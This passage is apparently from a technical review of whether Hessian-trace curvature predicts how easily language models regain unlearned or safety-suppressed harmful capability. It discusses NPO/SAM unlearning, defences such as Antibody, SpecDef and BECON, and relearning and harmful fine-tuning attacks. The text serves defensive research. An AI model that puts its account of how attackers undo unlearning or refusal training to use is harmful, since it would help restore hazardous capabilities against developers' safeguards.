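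In five networks, including larger ones for photographs, the penalty reduced the share of fragile weights by 6.5 to 12 percentage points. With the penalty, an attacker who searched for the most damaging bits needed 31 flips instead of 13 to reduce one photograph classifier to chance accuracy, and 29 instead of 11 for another. Even with the penalty, 15 random flips cut the accuracy of another classifier from 90% to 28%, compared with 18% without it.

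The trace formula can't explain these results. Flipping the most important bit of a weight can turn 0.002 into about 7 × 10³⁵, which is too large a change for a Taylor expansion around the original weights to describe. The penalty must have changed more about the networks than their curvature at the final weights. Pranto and colleagues found the greatest flattening in the layers near the output, where corruption also tends to do the most harm.

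The study shows that training small image classifiers to have a lower trace can make them more robust, but not that a lower trace predicts greater robustness among models trained in the ordinary way. The researchers also didn't fine-tune the models afterwards.

### From sharpness and generalization to transfer

Researchers first became interested in sharpness because it might predict generalization, or how well a network does on data it wasn't trained on. Reviewing this literature, Watts and colleagues call sharpness a useful predictor, citing Jiang and colleagues (2020). They add that researchers still debate the exact relationship, citing *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023). One complication is that some measures of sharpness differ between networks that compute the same function with different weights.

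Ju, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, brought fine-tuning into this debate. They prove an upper limit on the generalization gap, the difference between a fine-tuned network's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. Apart from constants and smaller terms, the limit is

Σₖ √(max vₖᵀHₖ⁺vₖ / n),

where n is the number of training examples and vₖ is the change that fine-tuning made to layer k. Hₖ⁺ is the Hessian for that layer with any negative eigenvalues set to zero, and the maximum is over examples. Across seven ways of fine-tuning, this quantity correlated well with the gaps that Ju and colleagues observed.

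Here too, the successful measure uses the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights. The trace appears only when that direction is unknown, in a much looser bound like the one derived earlier for fine-tuning from a minimum. Also, a small generalization gap does not indicate what the network forgot.

Researchers have also tested whether the trace predicts how well pretrained models learn new tasks. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models on molecules written as strings of characters, then fine-tuned them to predict molecular properties. They credit Liu and colleagues (2023) with showing that the trace can indicate how well ordinary language models transfer to new tasks, and wanted to know whether the same holds in chemistry.

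Sagawa and Kojima pretrained a model with 4.87 million weights for four passes through 42.4 billion tokens, saving it every quarter of a pass. At each checkpoint they estimated the Hessian trace of the pretraining loss and fine-tuned the model separately on 36 tasks. The trace fell almost steadily, while performance on the new tasks levelled off early and then fluctuated. The rank correlation between the trace and performance ranged from negative to positive depending on the task. They conclude that the trace does not reliably predict downstream performance and mainly reflects progress in pretraining.

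One reason for the failure is that each saved model has a single trace, which can't rise for one task and fall for another. Another is that the snapshots all came from one training run. The trace fell almost steadily during that run, so its rank correlation with a task's score mostly depends on whether that score improved over time. The pretraining loss also fell steadily and would have given much the same correlations. A better test would compare models from separate runs that have equal pretraining loss but different traces.

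In these models the trace fell as pretraining continued, whereas Watts and colleagues found that the curvature along the fine-tuning direction rose. The results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models, data, learning-rate schedules and measures of curvature. But they make it unsafe to assume that a model with a lower trace is less fragile. Sagawa and Kojima measured how well the models learned new tasks, not how much old knowledge they kept, so their result is more relevant to relearning than to forgetting. It covers only small chemical models and harmless tasks.

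### A forecast on new models

A correlation is more convincing if researchers fix the prediction in advance and then test it on models they haven't used before. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko did this in July 2026, but they studied how much the order of two fine-tuning steps matters, not forgetting or relearning.

If someone takes one gradient step on task A and then one on task B, the weights end up in a slightly different place than with the steps in the opposite order. Write g_A and g_B for the two gradients and H_A and H_B for the two Hessians. With step size h, the distance between the two end points, divided by the total distance moved, is approximately hκ, where

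κ = ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / ‖g_A + g_B‖.

The order starts to matter noticeably, by their definition, when this ratio reaches 10%. That happens at a step size of about 0.1/κ.

Ranking seven models by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian gave the same order as ranking them by median κ. This suggested that one eigenvalue per model could replace separate measurements for every pair of tasks. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko applied the formula they had fitted to these seven models to three new ones, without refitting it.

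For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the forecast step size was within a factor of 1.28 of the true one. For GPT-2-medium and OPT-350M, the order already mattered at the smallest step size tested, so the researchers couldn't tell how accurate the forecast was. The gradient predicted the effects of random weight changes about equally well inside and outside the range set by the forecast, so a related prediction that it would do better inside failed. The correlations were 0.882 inside and 0.871 outside for GPT-2-medium, and 0.999 inside and 1.000 outside for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

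The researchers therefore report that they could not confirm the forecast. Results for two of the three models were inconclusive, so this does not prove that the relationship is false. The researchers couldn't try the trace as an alternative because their estimates of it were too unstable.

The same researchers ran a stricter test on four new models and ten pairs of tasks, with worse results. They estimated the curvature term H_B g_A − H_A g_B on one sample of text, made the two updates with a second sample, and measured the effects on a third. When the first two samples were the same, the predicted and actual differences between the end points had a cosine similarity of 0.9987. With separate samples it was 0.043, which is nearly perpendicular. The squared error of the predicted effects on loss was about 561 times the error from always predicting no effect.

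Only 47 of the 120 combinations of model, pair and random seed were suitable for the test, which made the overall result invalid under the rules set in advance. The term is also harder to estimate than an ordinary trace because it is a difference between two products that each depend on the sample. Still, a developer who measures curvature on one set of harmful texts faces a similar problem, because an attacker will fine-tune on different texts.

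## Experiments on harmful and unlearned knowledge

Developers suppress harmful capability on purpose and attackers try to bring it back, so results on the ordinary forgetting of general capability may not carry over. Some researchers have tested harmful capability directly, by adding noise to models or by making the harmful loss flatter or sharper and then fine-tuning on harmful text.

### Random noise

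Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, added Gaussian noise to a model that already behaved harmfully. They had first trained Llama2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems mixed with a small share of harmful examples. This fine-tuning left it with a high harmful score, the share of replies to malicious instructions that a moderation model flags as harmful.

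Noise raised the harmful-content loss and lowered the harmful score, and more noise lowered the score further. The trace formula predicts this increase in loss for a model near a minimum of the harmful-content loss, where the trace is positive. But the noise also made the model worse at math. At the highest of four noise levels, it got only 0.7% of the problems right.

A model that can no longer do arithmetic may also be unable to write a coherent harmful answer, so the lower harmful score doesn't show that noise affects harmful behaviour in particular. Comparing the trace on harmful text with the trace on mathematics text would help settle this, but the experiment measured only losses and scores.

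In Chen and colleagues' basin experiments, by contrast, enough noise made refusals collapse. So noise damaged the behavior each model started with, whether compliance or refusal. A collapse in refusals doesn't prove that harmful capability has returned, because garbled answers also lower the refusal score.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the random noise with a weight change in the direction that raises the harmful-content loss fastest. During fine-tuning, they also trained the model so that this change would raise the loss as much as possible. This succeeded where random noise had failed: across several proportions of harmful data, the average harmful score fell by up to 21.2%, and task performance was 0.4% better than with ordinary safety training. The method deliberately makes the harmful loss steep in one direction. It suits a company that runs the fine-tuning itself and can apply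 the final change, but a person who has downloaded the weights can choose not to apply it.

### Noise inside an unlearned model

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the trace formula to explain how unlearning works, but with noise in the model's hidden representations instead of its weights. Hidden representations are the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Some unlearning methods, such as RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), train a model to turn its representations of harmful text into random vectors. Dang and colleagues treat this as adding small noise with variance μ to each representation. By the same calculation as for weights, the loss then rises on average by μ/2 times the trace of its Hessian with respect to the representation.

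Their explanation requires this trace to be positive, which they assume on the grounds that the loss is locally convex. They acknowledge that at a local maximum the trace would be negative and noise would lower the loss. To check, they compared the loss on WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions before and after unlearning and found that it had generally risen.

This is weak evidence about the trace because it comes from comparing finished unlearned models with the original, not from adding noise directly. RMU pushes the representations of all harmful text towards one fixed vector, so the linear term of the Taylor expansion need not average to zero, and the loss could rise even if the trace were negative.

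The second derivative of the loss can also differ in sign between representations and weights. Suppose the one-weight model of unlearning gives the harmful token the probability 1/(1 + exp(4 − w²x)), where x is a hidden representation. At w = 0.5 and x = 1, the second derivative is 0.0014 with respect to x but −1.93 with respect to w. On average, small noise would therefore raise the loss if added to x and lower it if added to w.

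Dang and colleagues also measured each layer's sensitivity to noise by adding Gaussian noise to its input and recording how much its first derivatives changed relative to their size. Sensitivity was much lower in the unlearned models than in the original, especially in the middle layers. Unlearning had made the layers flatter in this sense, but the knowledge was still there, and one attack on the models' internal activations raised biology scores from under 30% to between 46% and 62% across nine unlearning methods, compared with 64.5% before unlearning. Dang and colleagues suggest that noise sensitivity might indicate how hard a model is to unlearn, but leave that for future work.

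The researchers' own method adds noise to the representations of harmless text during unlearning, so that the model still answers harmless questions correctly when they contain a term from the harmful text. When the researchers fine-tuned the unlearned models on encyclopedia articles, the models trained with noise generally regained more hazardous knowledge than those trained without noise, though all still had much less of it than the original model. Other attacks showed no consistent difference. Training a model to tolerate noise on harmless text therefore did not protect it against relearning and may have made it more vulnerable.

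### Flattening the loss during unlearning

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, smoothed the loss on the harmful text itself. They started with NPO (negative preference optimization), an unlearning method that makes harmful text less probable than it was under the original model. They added SAM so that each update accounts for the nearby weights at which unlearning works worst. This is meant to keep the knowledge missing even if an attacker moves the weights a short distance.

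They unlearned biology from Zephyr-7B-beta, a chat model with 7 billion weights, and then fine-tuned it on small samples of the unlearned text. The table gives its percentage scores on the WMDP biology questions. Each relearning result is an average over five random samples.

| Unlearning method | Before relearning | Small sample | Twice as much text | Three times as much text | Small sample, two passes | Small sample, three passes |
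|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 60 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 37 | 41 |
| NPO with random smoothing | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 54 | 58 |
| NPO with a curvature penalty | 25 | 38 | 56 | 57 | 41 | 48 |
| NPO with a gradient penalty | 27 | 39 | 56 | 57 | 42 | 57 |
| NPO with weight averaging | 26 | 31 | 55 | 60 | 39 | 57 |

All five forms of smoothing reduced relearning, and SAM was best or tied for best in every setting. SAM lowered the MMLU score by two points. As the attacker used more text, SAM's advantage over plain NPO shrank from 13 points to 8. When the attacker repeated the same small sample, the advantage grew to more than 20 points. SAM thus seems better at preventing a model from learning more from a few repeated texts than at preventing it from learning from new ones. The published averages have no error bars, so small differences between methods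 may be due to chance.

SAM also helped two other unlearning methods, RMU and GradDiff, and it helped models unlearn text from the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles. It also helped when models were fine-tuned on unrelated data, such as news topics and film reviews.

SAM gave little protection when its step was a tenth of the usual size, and it interfered with unlearning when the step was ten times the usual size. A Hessian trace describes the loss only very close to the current weights, so it could miss the property that provided protection at the usual step size.

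### Which loss becomes flatter

All these methods smooth the forget loss, the quantity that unlearning minimises. It is a different function from the harmful-content loss, and the difference affects the sign of the trace. Write L for a model's total loss on a harmful text, L₀ for the original model's loss on it, and β for a positive constant. The NPO forget loss, in the form that Dang and colleagues give, is then

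F = (2/β) ln(1 + exp(−β(L − L₀))).

It falls as L rises. Differentiating twice with respect to the weights and taking the trace gives

trace for F = −2q × (trace for L) + 2βq(1 − q)‖g‖²,

where g is the gradient of L, and q = 1/(1 + exp(β(L − L₀))).

Random smoothing minimises the average of F over Gaussian noise in the weights. To second order, this average is F plus half the noise variance times the Hessian trace of F. Smoothing therefore favours a shorter harmful gradient and, because the harmful-content loss enters F with a minus sign, a larger trace for that loss. A larger trace means that noise raises the harmful-content loss more, which is what a defender wants. Choosing the model with the smaller harmful-content trace because "smoother is safer" would do the opposite of what this method does.

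The forget loss can also become flat while the harmful-content loss stays steep. The gradient of F is 2q times as long as g. If β is 0.1 and the loss on a 500-token text has risen by 0.2 per token, L − L₀ is 100 and the gradient of F is about 1/11,000 as long as g. An attacker who trains directly on the text uses g rather than the gradient of F.

Fan and colleagues did plot the ordinary prediction loss on the harmful text along two random directions in weight space. It was sharp around the NPO model and smoother around the others. The curvature along a single random direction gives an estimate of the trace, up to a known factor, so such plots come close to measuring it. However, they compared the plots by eye, and "sharp" could describe either a narrow peak or a narrow valley, which have traces of opposite sign.

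### The same comparison on another model

Rosati and colleagues compared defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including NPO with and without SAM. They fine-tuned each unlearned model at five learning rates, with three runs per rate, until it scored above 60% on the WMDP biology questions. The figures after ± show the spread between runs.

| Learning rate | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | not reached: 50.6% ± 2.2 after 510 steps | not reached: 45.6% ± 1.4 after 510 steps |
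| Second | 66 ± 11 steps | 73 ± 11 steps |
| Third | 46 ± 11 steps | 46 ± 5 steps |
| Fourth | 40 steps | 43 ± 5 steps |
| Highest | 46 ± 25 steps | 63 ± 11 steps |

SAM's advantage at the four higher rates is within the noise. The averages are consistent with the researchers testing each model every ten steps. Three runs of 60, 60 and 80 steps would give 66 ± 11, and runs of 60, 80 and 80 would give 73 ± 11. The 7-step gap at the second rate could therefore come from one run in three finishing 20 steps later, and the 3-step gap at the fourth rate from one run finishing 10 steps later. The gap at the highest rate is 17 steps, with a standard error of about 16.

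The evidence for SAM is strongest at the lowest rate, where the SAM model scored 5 points lower after 510 steps, about three times the standard error of the difference. This is suggestive at most, because each method had only three runs and this is the strongest result from five rates.

Starting scores don't explain the pattern. The NPO model began at 28.2% and the SAM model at 27.5%, so the attacker had only slightly more to regain against SAM. Among the other defences, a low starting score did not guarantee slow relearning. The model unlearned with ELM began lowest, at 20.4%, but at the highest rate it was the fastest unlearned model to pass 60%, in about 20 steps. TAR, the defence that Tamirisa and colleagues designed, began at 29.0% and took about 66 steps.

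Unlearning also added little to an attacker's work in absolute terms. At the fourth rate, the Llama model without any unlearning began at 48.2% and passed 60% in 20 steps, compared with 40 for NPO and 43 for NPO with SAM. Unlearning itself accounted for 20 of the 23 extra steps, and SAM for the other 3.

The large effect on Zephyr and the small one on Llama may both be real, since the studies used different models and measured different outcomes. Fan and colleagues measured how much a model regained from a small, fixed amount of text, whereas Rosati and colleagues kept training until the model's score passed a high threshold. SAM may limit what an attacker gains from a few texts without much delaying one who has many. A developer who wanted to predict relearning from curvature would therefore have to specify how much text and training the attacker has.

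### Flattening a safety-trained model

The same approach can protect refusal training. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data. During safety training, the defence penalises how much a small step along the harmful gradient would reduce the harmful-content loss. This is nearly the same penalty as in the plateau method described earlier. A model can score low on this measure whatever the size of its Hessian trace.

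In their main test, Nguyen and colleagues replaced some of the problems in a mathematics dataset with harmful examples and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the mixture. They then gave it 699 malicious prompts and counted the replies that a moderation model flagged. The table shows the results as the parts of the defence are added one at a time, and each figure is an average over three runs.

| Defence | Harmful score | Mathematics accuracy |
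|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| With flattening | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| With harmful examples also given less weight in fine-tuning | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| With extra refusal training (full method) | 1.2% | 15.1% |

Flattening accounts for about half of the total reduction. Only the flattening and the extra refusal training happen before release, so an attacker who runs the fine-tuning would not apply the weighting. The final figure of 1.2% is therefore not evidence about open weights. The second row comes closer to such evidence, although it involves mostly harmless data and an attacker might use only harmful text.

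Booster, an earlier defence, makes nearly the same update during safety training but keeps the strength of the penalty constant. Its harmful score in the same test was 9.1%, lower than the 13.0% for flattening alone. Nguyen and colleagues adjust the strength at every step to guarantee progress towards a flatter harmful loss, so Booster's better result suggests that more careful flattening does not necessarily give more protection. However, the two methods may have flattened the loss by different amounts, and a fair comparison would require knowing the sharpness each achieved.

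Results for the full method also depended on the customer's data. With general instructions instead of mathematics, its harmful score was 24.2%, compared with 39.5% for ordinary safety training, though each figure comes from a single run. On mathematics, the full method kept the score below 1% for two newer models, Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

### Making the loss sharper

Rosati and colleagues' defence, SpecDef, takes the opposite approach by stretching some weight matrices by a chosen multiplier. Even a multiplier of one billion changed scores on five benchmarks by at most about one point. Rosati and colleagues found that the largest singular value of the Hessian in several networks rose with the size of the stretched weights, as did the number of steps needed for training.

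Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef with a multiplier of 10,000 to the model unlearned with ELM. Every relearning run diverged, at all five learning rates, and the final biology scores were between 17% and 20%. They count a run as diverged when the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubles, and they treat this as a success for the defender because a broken model is of no use to an attacker. The published table lists 10 steps for these runs, which is how long the model took to break down, not to relearn.

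Another experiment shows how large the speed-up from moderate multipliers can be. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers, until its harmfulness score passed 60% or it diverged. These are the results at the lowest learning rate:

| Multiplier | Steps until harmful or diverged | Final harmfulness score | Runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
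| 1 (no defence) | 293 ± 11 | 62% | none |
| 1,000 | 33 ± 15 | 67% | at least one of three |
| 2,500 | 20 ± 10 | 65% | at least one of three |
| 10,000 | 13 ± 5 | 62% | at least one of three |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 4% | all |

With a multiplier of 1,000, the final scores vary so little that all three runs must have passed 60%. The sharper model therefore became harmful about nine times as fast as the undefended one, though with some damage to its ordinary abilities. GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model from OpenAI, behaved the same way. Without a defence, it took 580 steps at the lowest rate tested to reach a score of 61%. With a multiplier of 1,000, it reached 67% in about 16 steps, and with 10,000, every run diverged.

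This is the cleanest experiment on curvature and recovery, because the defended and undefended models compute the same function and so have the same harmful-content loss, test scores and knowledge. As sharpness increased, the number of steps to recovery first fell steeply, and then recovery stopped altogether, so sharper models were not consistently slower or faster to recover. The sharpness at which recovery stops depends on the attacker's learning rate and the task. On the unlearned biology model, a multiplier of 1,000 was already enough to make every run diverge at four of the five learning rates.

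Results with other training algorithms were similar. Rosati and colleagues tried three that adapt to curvature, and all of them failed on the biology task once the multiplier was high enough. At each of the three learning rates tested, Muon, the most successful of these algorithms, learned faster with a multiplier of 1,000 than without one.

They also protected a version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, after earlier training had removed its ability to produce nudity. After fine-tuning meant to restore that ability, the protected version produced no nude images from 205 prompts. The unprotected version produced about 119, and a version protected with IMMA, an earlier defence, produced about 62.

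The two-layer toy network with loss ½(ab − 1)² shows how the trace would probably behave here, although Rosati and colleagues did not need it for their work. Changing the weights from a = b = 1 to a = 10,000 and b = 0.0001 leaves the output unchanged but raises the trace from 2 to 100 million. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 would then raise the loss by 0.5 on average, compared with 0.00000001 at a = b = 1. A real model protected by SpecDef should be similarly fragile. Consistent with this, Rosati and colleagues report that rounding the weights to fewer bits immediately destroyed such models.

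SpecDef makes the loss sharper on all data, not just harmful text, so it also obstructs harmless fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues proved that a skilled attacker can also undo it.

### Combining weak gradients and poor conditioning

Nguyen and colleagues combine both approaches in one defence, BECON, based on their theory that relearning is slow when the harmful gradient is small and the condition number is large. They report that BECON protected models against harmful fine-tuning, through fine-tuning services and on open weights, and against relearning after unlearning, while largely preserving general ability. If the two parts work together, neither flatness nor sharpness alone would be the right measure.

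How BECON estimates curvature limits what its success can prove. It divides a batch of harmful text into K smaller batches and computes the average gradient gₖ on each. Apart from a constant factor, it approximates the Hessian by

Σₖ gₖgₖᵀ.

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is at least the largest squared gradient length among the small batches, and the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is at most the smallest squared length. BECON raises the largest length and lowers the smallest to increase the condition number.

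However, the matrix has at most K non-zero eigenvalues, while the full Hessian of a language model has billions of eigenvalues. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the approximation can be far above the smallest curvature of the harmful loss. The theory behind the approximation also requires tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, but the implementation uses the actual harmful tokens. In the one-weight model of unlearning, this substitution gave a curvature estimate of 3.63, when the true curvature was −1.72.

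With the actual tokens, each gₖ is an ordinary harmful gradient, so the two parts of the defence conflict. One shortens the gradient on the whole batch, and the other lengthens the gradient on at least one piece of it. Both can succeed if the gradients on different pieces partly cancel. But if an attacker trains on text like the piece with the long gradient, that cancellation would not occur, and the defence might not slow the attacker down.

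The trace of the approximate Hessian is the sum of the squared gradient lengths. Raising one length and lowering another could either increase or decrease this sum. A developer could therefore calculate the trace during BECON training with almost no extra computation and still not know whether a high or low value was a good sign.

### Longer fine-tuning

Defences that look strong after a few steps often fail later. Wang and colleagues tracked the harmful-content loss while fine-tuning three models, one with ordinary safety training, one defended with Vaccine and one defended with RepNoise. The models began with different losses, but in all three the loss fell as training went on and the harmful score rose, though more slowly in the defended models. Measuring the loss at release would have shown differences between the models, but not that all three would end up harmful.

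When Nguyen and colleagues trained longer on the customer's data, Booster's harmful score rose substantially between 10 and 100 passes, while Antibody's stayed below 10%. Antibody also withstood higher learning rates up to a point, after which its score began to climb. It is unclear how much of this resistance comes from the flattened loss, because the full method also gives harmful examples less weight throughout fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues caution against relying on flattening alone, because even small harmful gradients can add up over many updates.

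A larger share of harmful data had a similar effect. When Nguyen and colleagues raised the share of harmful examples fivefold, the harmful score rose from 1.8% to 13.5% with Booster and from 10.7% to 27.9% with ordinary safety training. Booster still helped at the highest share, but the protection measured in a mild test would have poorly predicted the protection in a harsher one.

### Whether either direction predicts recovery

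In these experiments, flattening usually reduced recovery when the attacker fine-tuned on little text or only briefly, or when most of the data was harmless. This supports flattening as a training method but gives much weaker support for curvature as a predictor, since SAM, Antibody and Booster all work largely by shrinking the gradient of the harmful-content loss. A developer using these results to compare finished models should therefore start by measuring that gradient and the loss itself. Even with those measurements, Fan and colleagues' results on Zephyr would have overstated how much SAM slows relearning on Llama.

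Extreme sharpness prevented recovery by making models untrainable, while moderate sharpness sped it up. The pretrained models that developers would realistically compare are all trainable, so their differences in sharpness are more likely to resemble the moderate multipliers than the extreme ones. If the results for moderate multipliers carried over, the sharper model would relearn faster under an adaptive algorithm such as AdamW. But SpecDef changes curvature without changing what the model has learned, whereas two separately pretrained models also differ in their knowledge.

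The experiments don't even establish whether a larger or smaller trace makes harmful capability harder to recover. Random smoothing of the forget loss, which favours a larger trace on harmful text, reduced relearning on Zephyr. SpecDef, which should increase the trace enormously, either sped up harmful fine-tuning or broke the model, depending on the multiplier. To test the trace as a predictor, researchers would have to measure it on several models with equal harmful-content loss and similar gradients, then fine-tune them all in the same way.

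## Using the trace to choose pretrained weights

The proposed rule is for a developer choosing which of several checkpoints, or saved sets of pretrained weights, to release. The developer discards every checkpoint that predicts general text clearly worse than the best one. They then estimate the Hessian trace of the harmful-content loss for the rest, using the same harmful text each time, and release the checkpoint with the most favourable value. This takes little compute compared with pretraining and leaves the model unchanged.

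No published paper or post appears to propose or test this rule. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts and colleagues recommend choosing pretraining methods partly by how well the resulting models withstand later weight changes, but their goal is to preserve capability. Zheng and colleagues come closer because they compare curvature on a harmful task with curvature on a general one. But they use the condition number instead of the trace, and they train models to change it rather than choosing among finished models.

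### Which value is favourable

A model that has the harmful capability and a model that lacks it can call for opposite choices. Take a model with one output f and a single harmful example with answer y, and let the loss be L = ½(f − y)². Apart from a term for the curvature of f itself, the Hessian trace is ‖∇f‖², the squared length of the output's gradient. The gradient of the loss is g = (f − y)∇f, so

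‖g‖² = 2L × trace.

If the model already gives the harmful answer, the harmful-content loss L and its gradient g are zero, and noise raises the loss more when the trace is larger. If it doesn't, a small gradient step of size h lowers the loss by about h‖g‖², which is 2hL × trace, so a larger trace means faster relearning.

The formula is exact for the two-layer toy network because its output ab is linear in each weight. The table compares two versions of the network that compute the same function.

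| | a = b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Harmful answer is 1 (already learned): average rise in loss from noise with s = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Harmful answer is 2 (not learned): fall in loss from one step of size 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.095 |

A defender would prefer the version with the larger trace if the network has already learned the harmful answer, and the version with the smaller trace if it hasn't. The preference for the smaller trace depends on the step size being fixed, because an attacker who tunes the step size can train either version to give the new answer in one step.

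With many harmful examples, the gradients on different examples can partly cancel, so 2L × trace is an upper limit on ‖g‖². A small trace would then imply a small gradient, but the gradient could also be small when the trace is large. For next-token loss, the squared gradient can exceed this limit when the model is confidently wrong. In the one-weight model of unlearning with w = 1, for example, the squared gradient is 3.63, while 2L times the Gauss-Newton trace is 1.1. So the reversal is plausible for language models, but this calculation doesn't prove it.

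A model with refusal training can be in one state on some text and in the other state on different text. The developer might then want a large trace on technical prose and a small one on compliant answers to harmful requests.

If a model openly has the harmful capability, the rule doesn't prevent deliberate misuse, because anyone can use the released weights unchanged. A large trace could help only when people change the weights for other reasons, such as saving memory or fine-tuning on harmless data, and the harmful capability weakens as a side effect.

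### Whether general and harmful traces move together

A developer releasing a capable model would want harmful knowledge to be fragile and everything else to be robust. This requires a large Hessian trace on harmful text and a small one on general text, and the two may be hard to control separately. Models pretrained with SAM or higher learning rates keep more of their general capability after fine-tuning. This suggests that they would also keep more of their harmful capability, though nobody appears to have tested it.

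One reason to expect this is that most words in a harmful technical text are ordinary words, and the same layers process harmful and ordinary text. The scale of the weights also affects both traces. If the toy network multiplies its input x by a and then by b, its trace on that input is x²(a² + b²), so rescaling the weights changes the trace by the same factor for every input.

However, a lower overall trace does not guarantee a lower harmful trace. If one token in a thousand comes from harmful text and the two traces are equal, harmful text contributes about a thousandth of the overall trace. A training method could therefore halve the overall trace while doubling the harmful trace.

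Experiments by Zheng and colleagues suggest that curvature on two tasks tends to move together unless training is designed to separate them. They trained a set of features and used the condition number to measure how hard it would be to fit a linear model on top of them. In one experiment, the general task was to predict a house's lot size, and predicting its sale price stood in for the harmful task. When they tried only to raise the harmful task's condition number, it rose 90-fold, but the general task's rose 72-fold as well. When they also rewarded a low condition number on the general task, the harmful task's rose 19-fold and the general task's fell to about a twentieth of its starting value.

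Image classifiers behaved similarly. The researchers tested a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, using Country211, another image dataset, as the harmful task. When they tried only to raise the harmful condition number, it rose 69-fold, but the general one also rose 64-fold. When they also tried to keep the general one low, the harmful one rose 21-fold, the general one fell by 30%, and ImageNet accuracy improved slightly. ResNet18, a smaller network, lost about three percentage points of accuracy with the same method.

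These results cover the condition number of one linear layer and use harmless stand-in tasks, but they show that a training method can separate the two curvatures. A developer who only chooses among finished checkpoints must rely on ordinary training having already separated them.

How much the harmful and general condition numbers can differ depends on the data. In the linear setting, Zheng and colleagues show that the Hessian is θᵀKθ, where θ is the matrix of features and K describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. If the harmful and general data have the same principal directions in the same order, no choice of θ can both maximize the harmful condition number and minimize the general one.

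A similar limit applies to the trace. Each trace is the sum of θᵢᵀKθᵢ over the columns of θ, so the ratio of the harmful trace to the general trace must lie between the smallest and largest ratios of harmful to general variation in any direction. If the variation in the two kinds of data differs by at most 20% in every direction, the traces also differ by at most 20%, whatever features the model has. Harmful biology may resemble ordinary biology closely enough for this limit to matter.

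### Using a ratio instead

The developer could rank checkpoints by the harmful trace divided by the general trace. For small isotropic noise, this ratio is the expected rise in harmful-content loss divided by the expected rise in general loss.

Suppose one checkpoint has a trace of 6,000 on both harmful and general text, and another has 4,000 on harmful text and 2,000 on general text. Noise that raises general loss by 0.01 raises harmful-content loss by 0.01 in the first checkpoint and by 0.02 in the second. The second therefore loses more harmful capability for the same general damage, although choosing the larger harmful trace would favour the first.

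Zheng and colleagues' "relative immunization ratio" is a precedent. It divides the factor by which the harmful condition number changes by the factor by which the general one changes. In the house-price experiment, the ratio was 1.2 when they targeted only the harmful task and 356 with both aims. Targeting only the harmful task raised its condition number 90-fold, which looks like a success on its own, but the ratio shows that the general condition number rose nearly as much.

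The trace ratio would be harder to use on language models. If each trace has an independent error of 10%, the ratio has an error of about 14%, and the difference between two ratios near 1 has an error of about 0.2. Using the same probes for both traces may cancel some of this error. If harmful and general text are so similar that the true ratios differ by only a few percent, the ranking would still mostly reflect noise. The ratio is also unstable if the general trace is close to zero.

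The Hessian trace of the harmful-content loss has no clear use for choosing pretrained weights if the model lacks the harmful capability. In such a model, the general loss is near its minimum when its trace is measured, but the harmful loss is far from one. A high ratio of the harmful trace to the general trace could mean that the model would relearn the capability faster.

### The same function with different weights

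Dinh and colleagues (2017) objected to sharpness measures because networks that behave identically can have very different curvature, and the objection also applies to the trace. In the toy network with loss ½(ab − 1)², the trace at zero loss is a² + 1/a², which has no upper limit even though ab is always 1. A developer could therefore move a checkpoint up or down the ranking without changing its behavior, and an attacker could reverse the change.

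Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, tested how such rescaling affects learning. They trained two 64 × 64 matrices so that their product matched a target matrix. In one version, they multiplied one matrix by 100 and divided the other by 100 before training, which left the product unchanged but made the trace about 5,000 times as large.

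With stochastic gradient descent, the rescaled version diverged at two of three learning rates and stalled at the third, with a far higher loss than the balanced version. With Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, it converged at all three rates, though more slowly than the balanced version. The larger trace went with slower learning here, the opposite of what happened in the toy network at a fixed step size.

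One could adjust the trace for the scale of the weights. One adjustment multiplies each diagonal entry of the Hessian by the square of the corresponding weight before summing. In the toy network this gives 2a²b², which is 2 whenever b = 1/a. Another adjustment multiplies each layer's trace by the layer's mean squared weight, as in the earlier formula for noise scaled to each layer.

Both adjustments can fail in a slightly larger network. Suppose the first layer has weights p₁ and p₂, the second has q₁ and q₂, and the loss is ½(p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ − 2)². Every row of the table describes the same function with zero loss.

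| Weights | Plain trace | Adjusted for each weight | Adjusted for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = (1, 1), q = (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| p = (10, 10), q = (0.1, 0.1) | 200.02 | 4 | 4 |
| p = (10, 0.1), q = (0.1, 10) | 200.02 | 4 | 10,002 |
| p = (√2, 0), q = (√2, 0) | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Adjusting for each weight corrects for any rescaling, but not for the change in the last row, which mixes the two hidden units. Mixing them leaves the network's output unchanged only if there is no activation function between the layers. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that a language model's attention layers contain pairs of matrices with no activation function between them.

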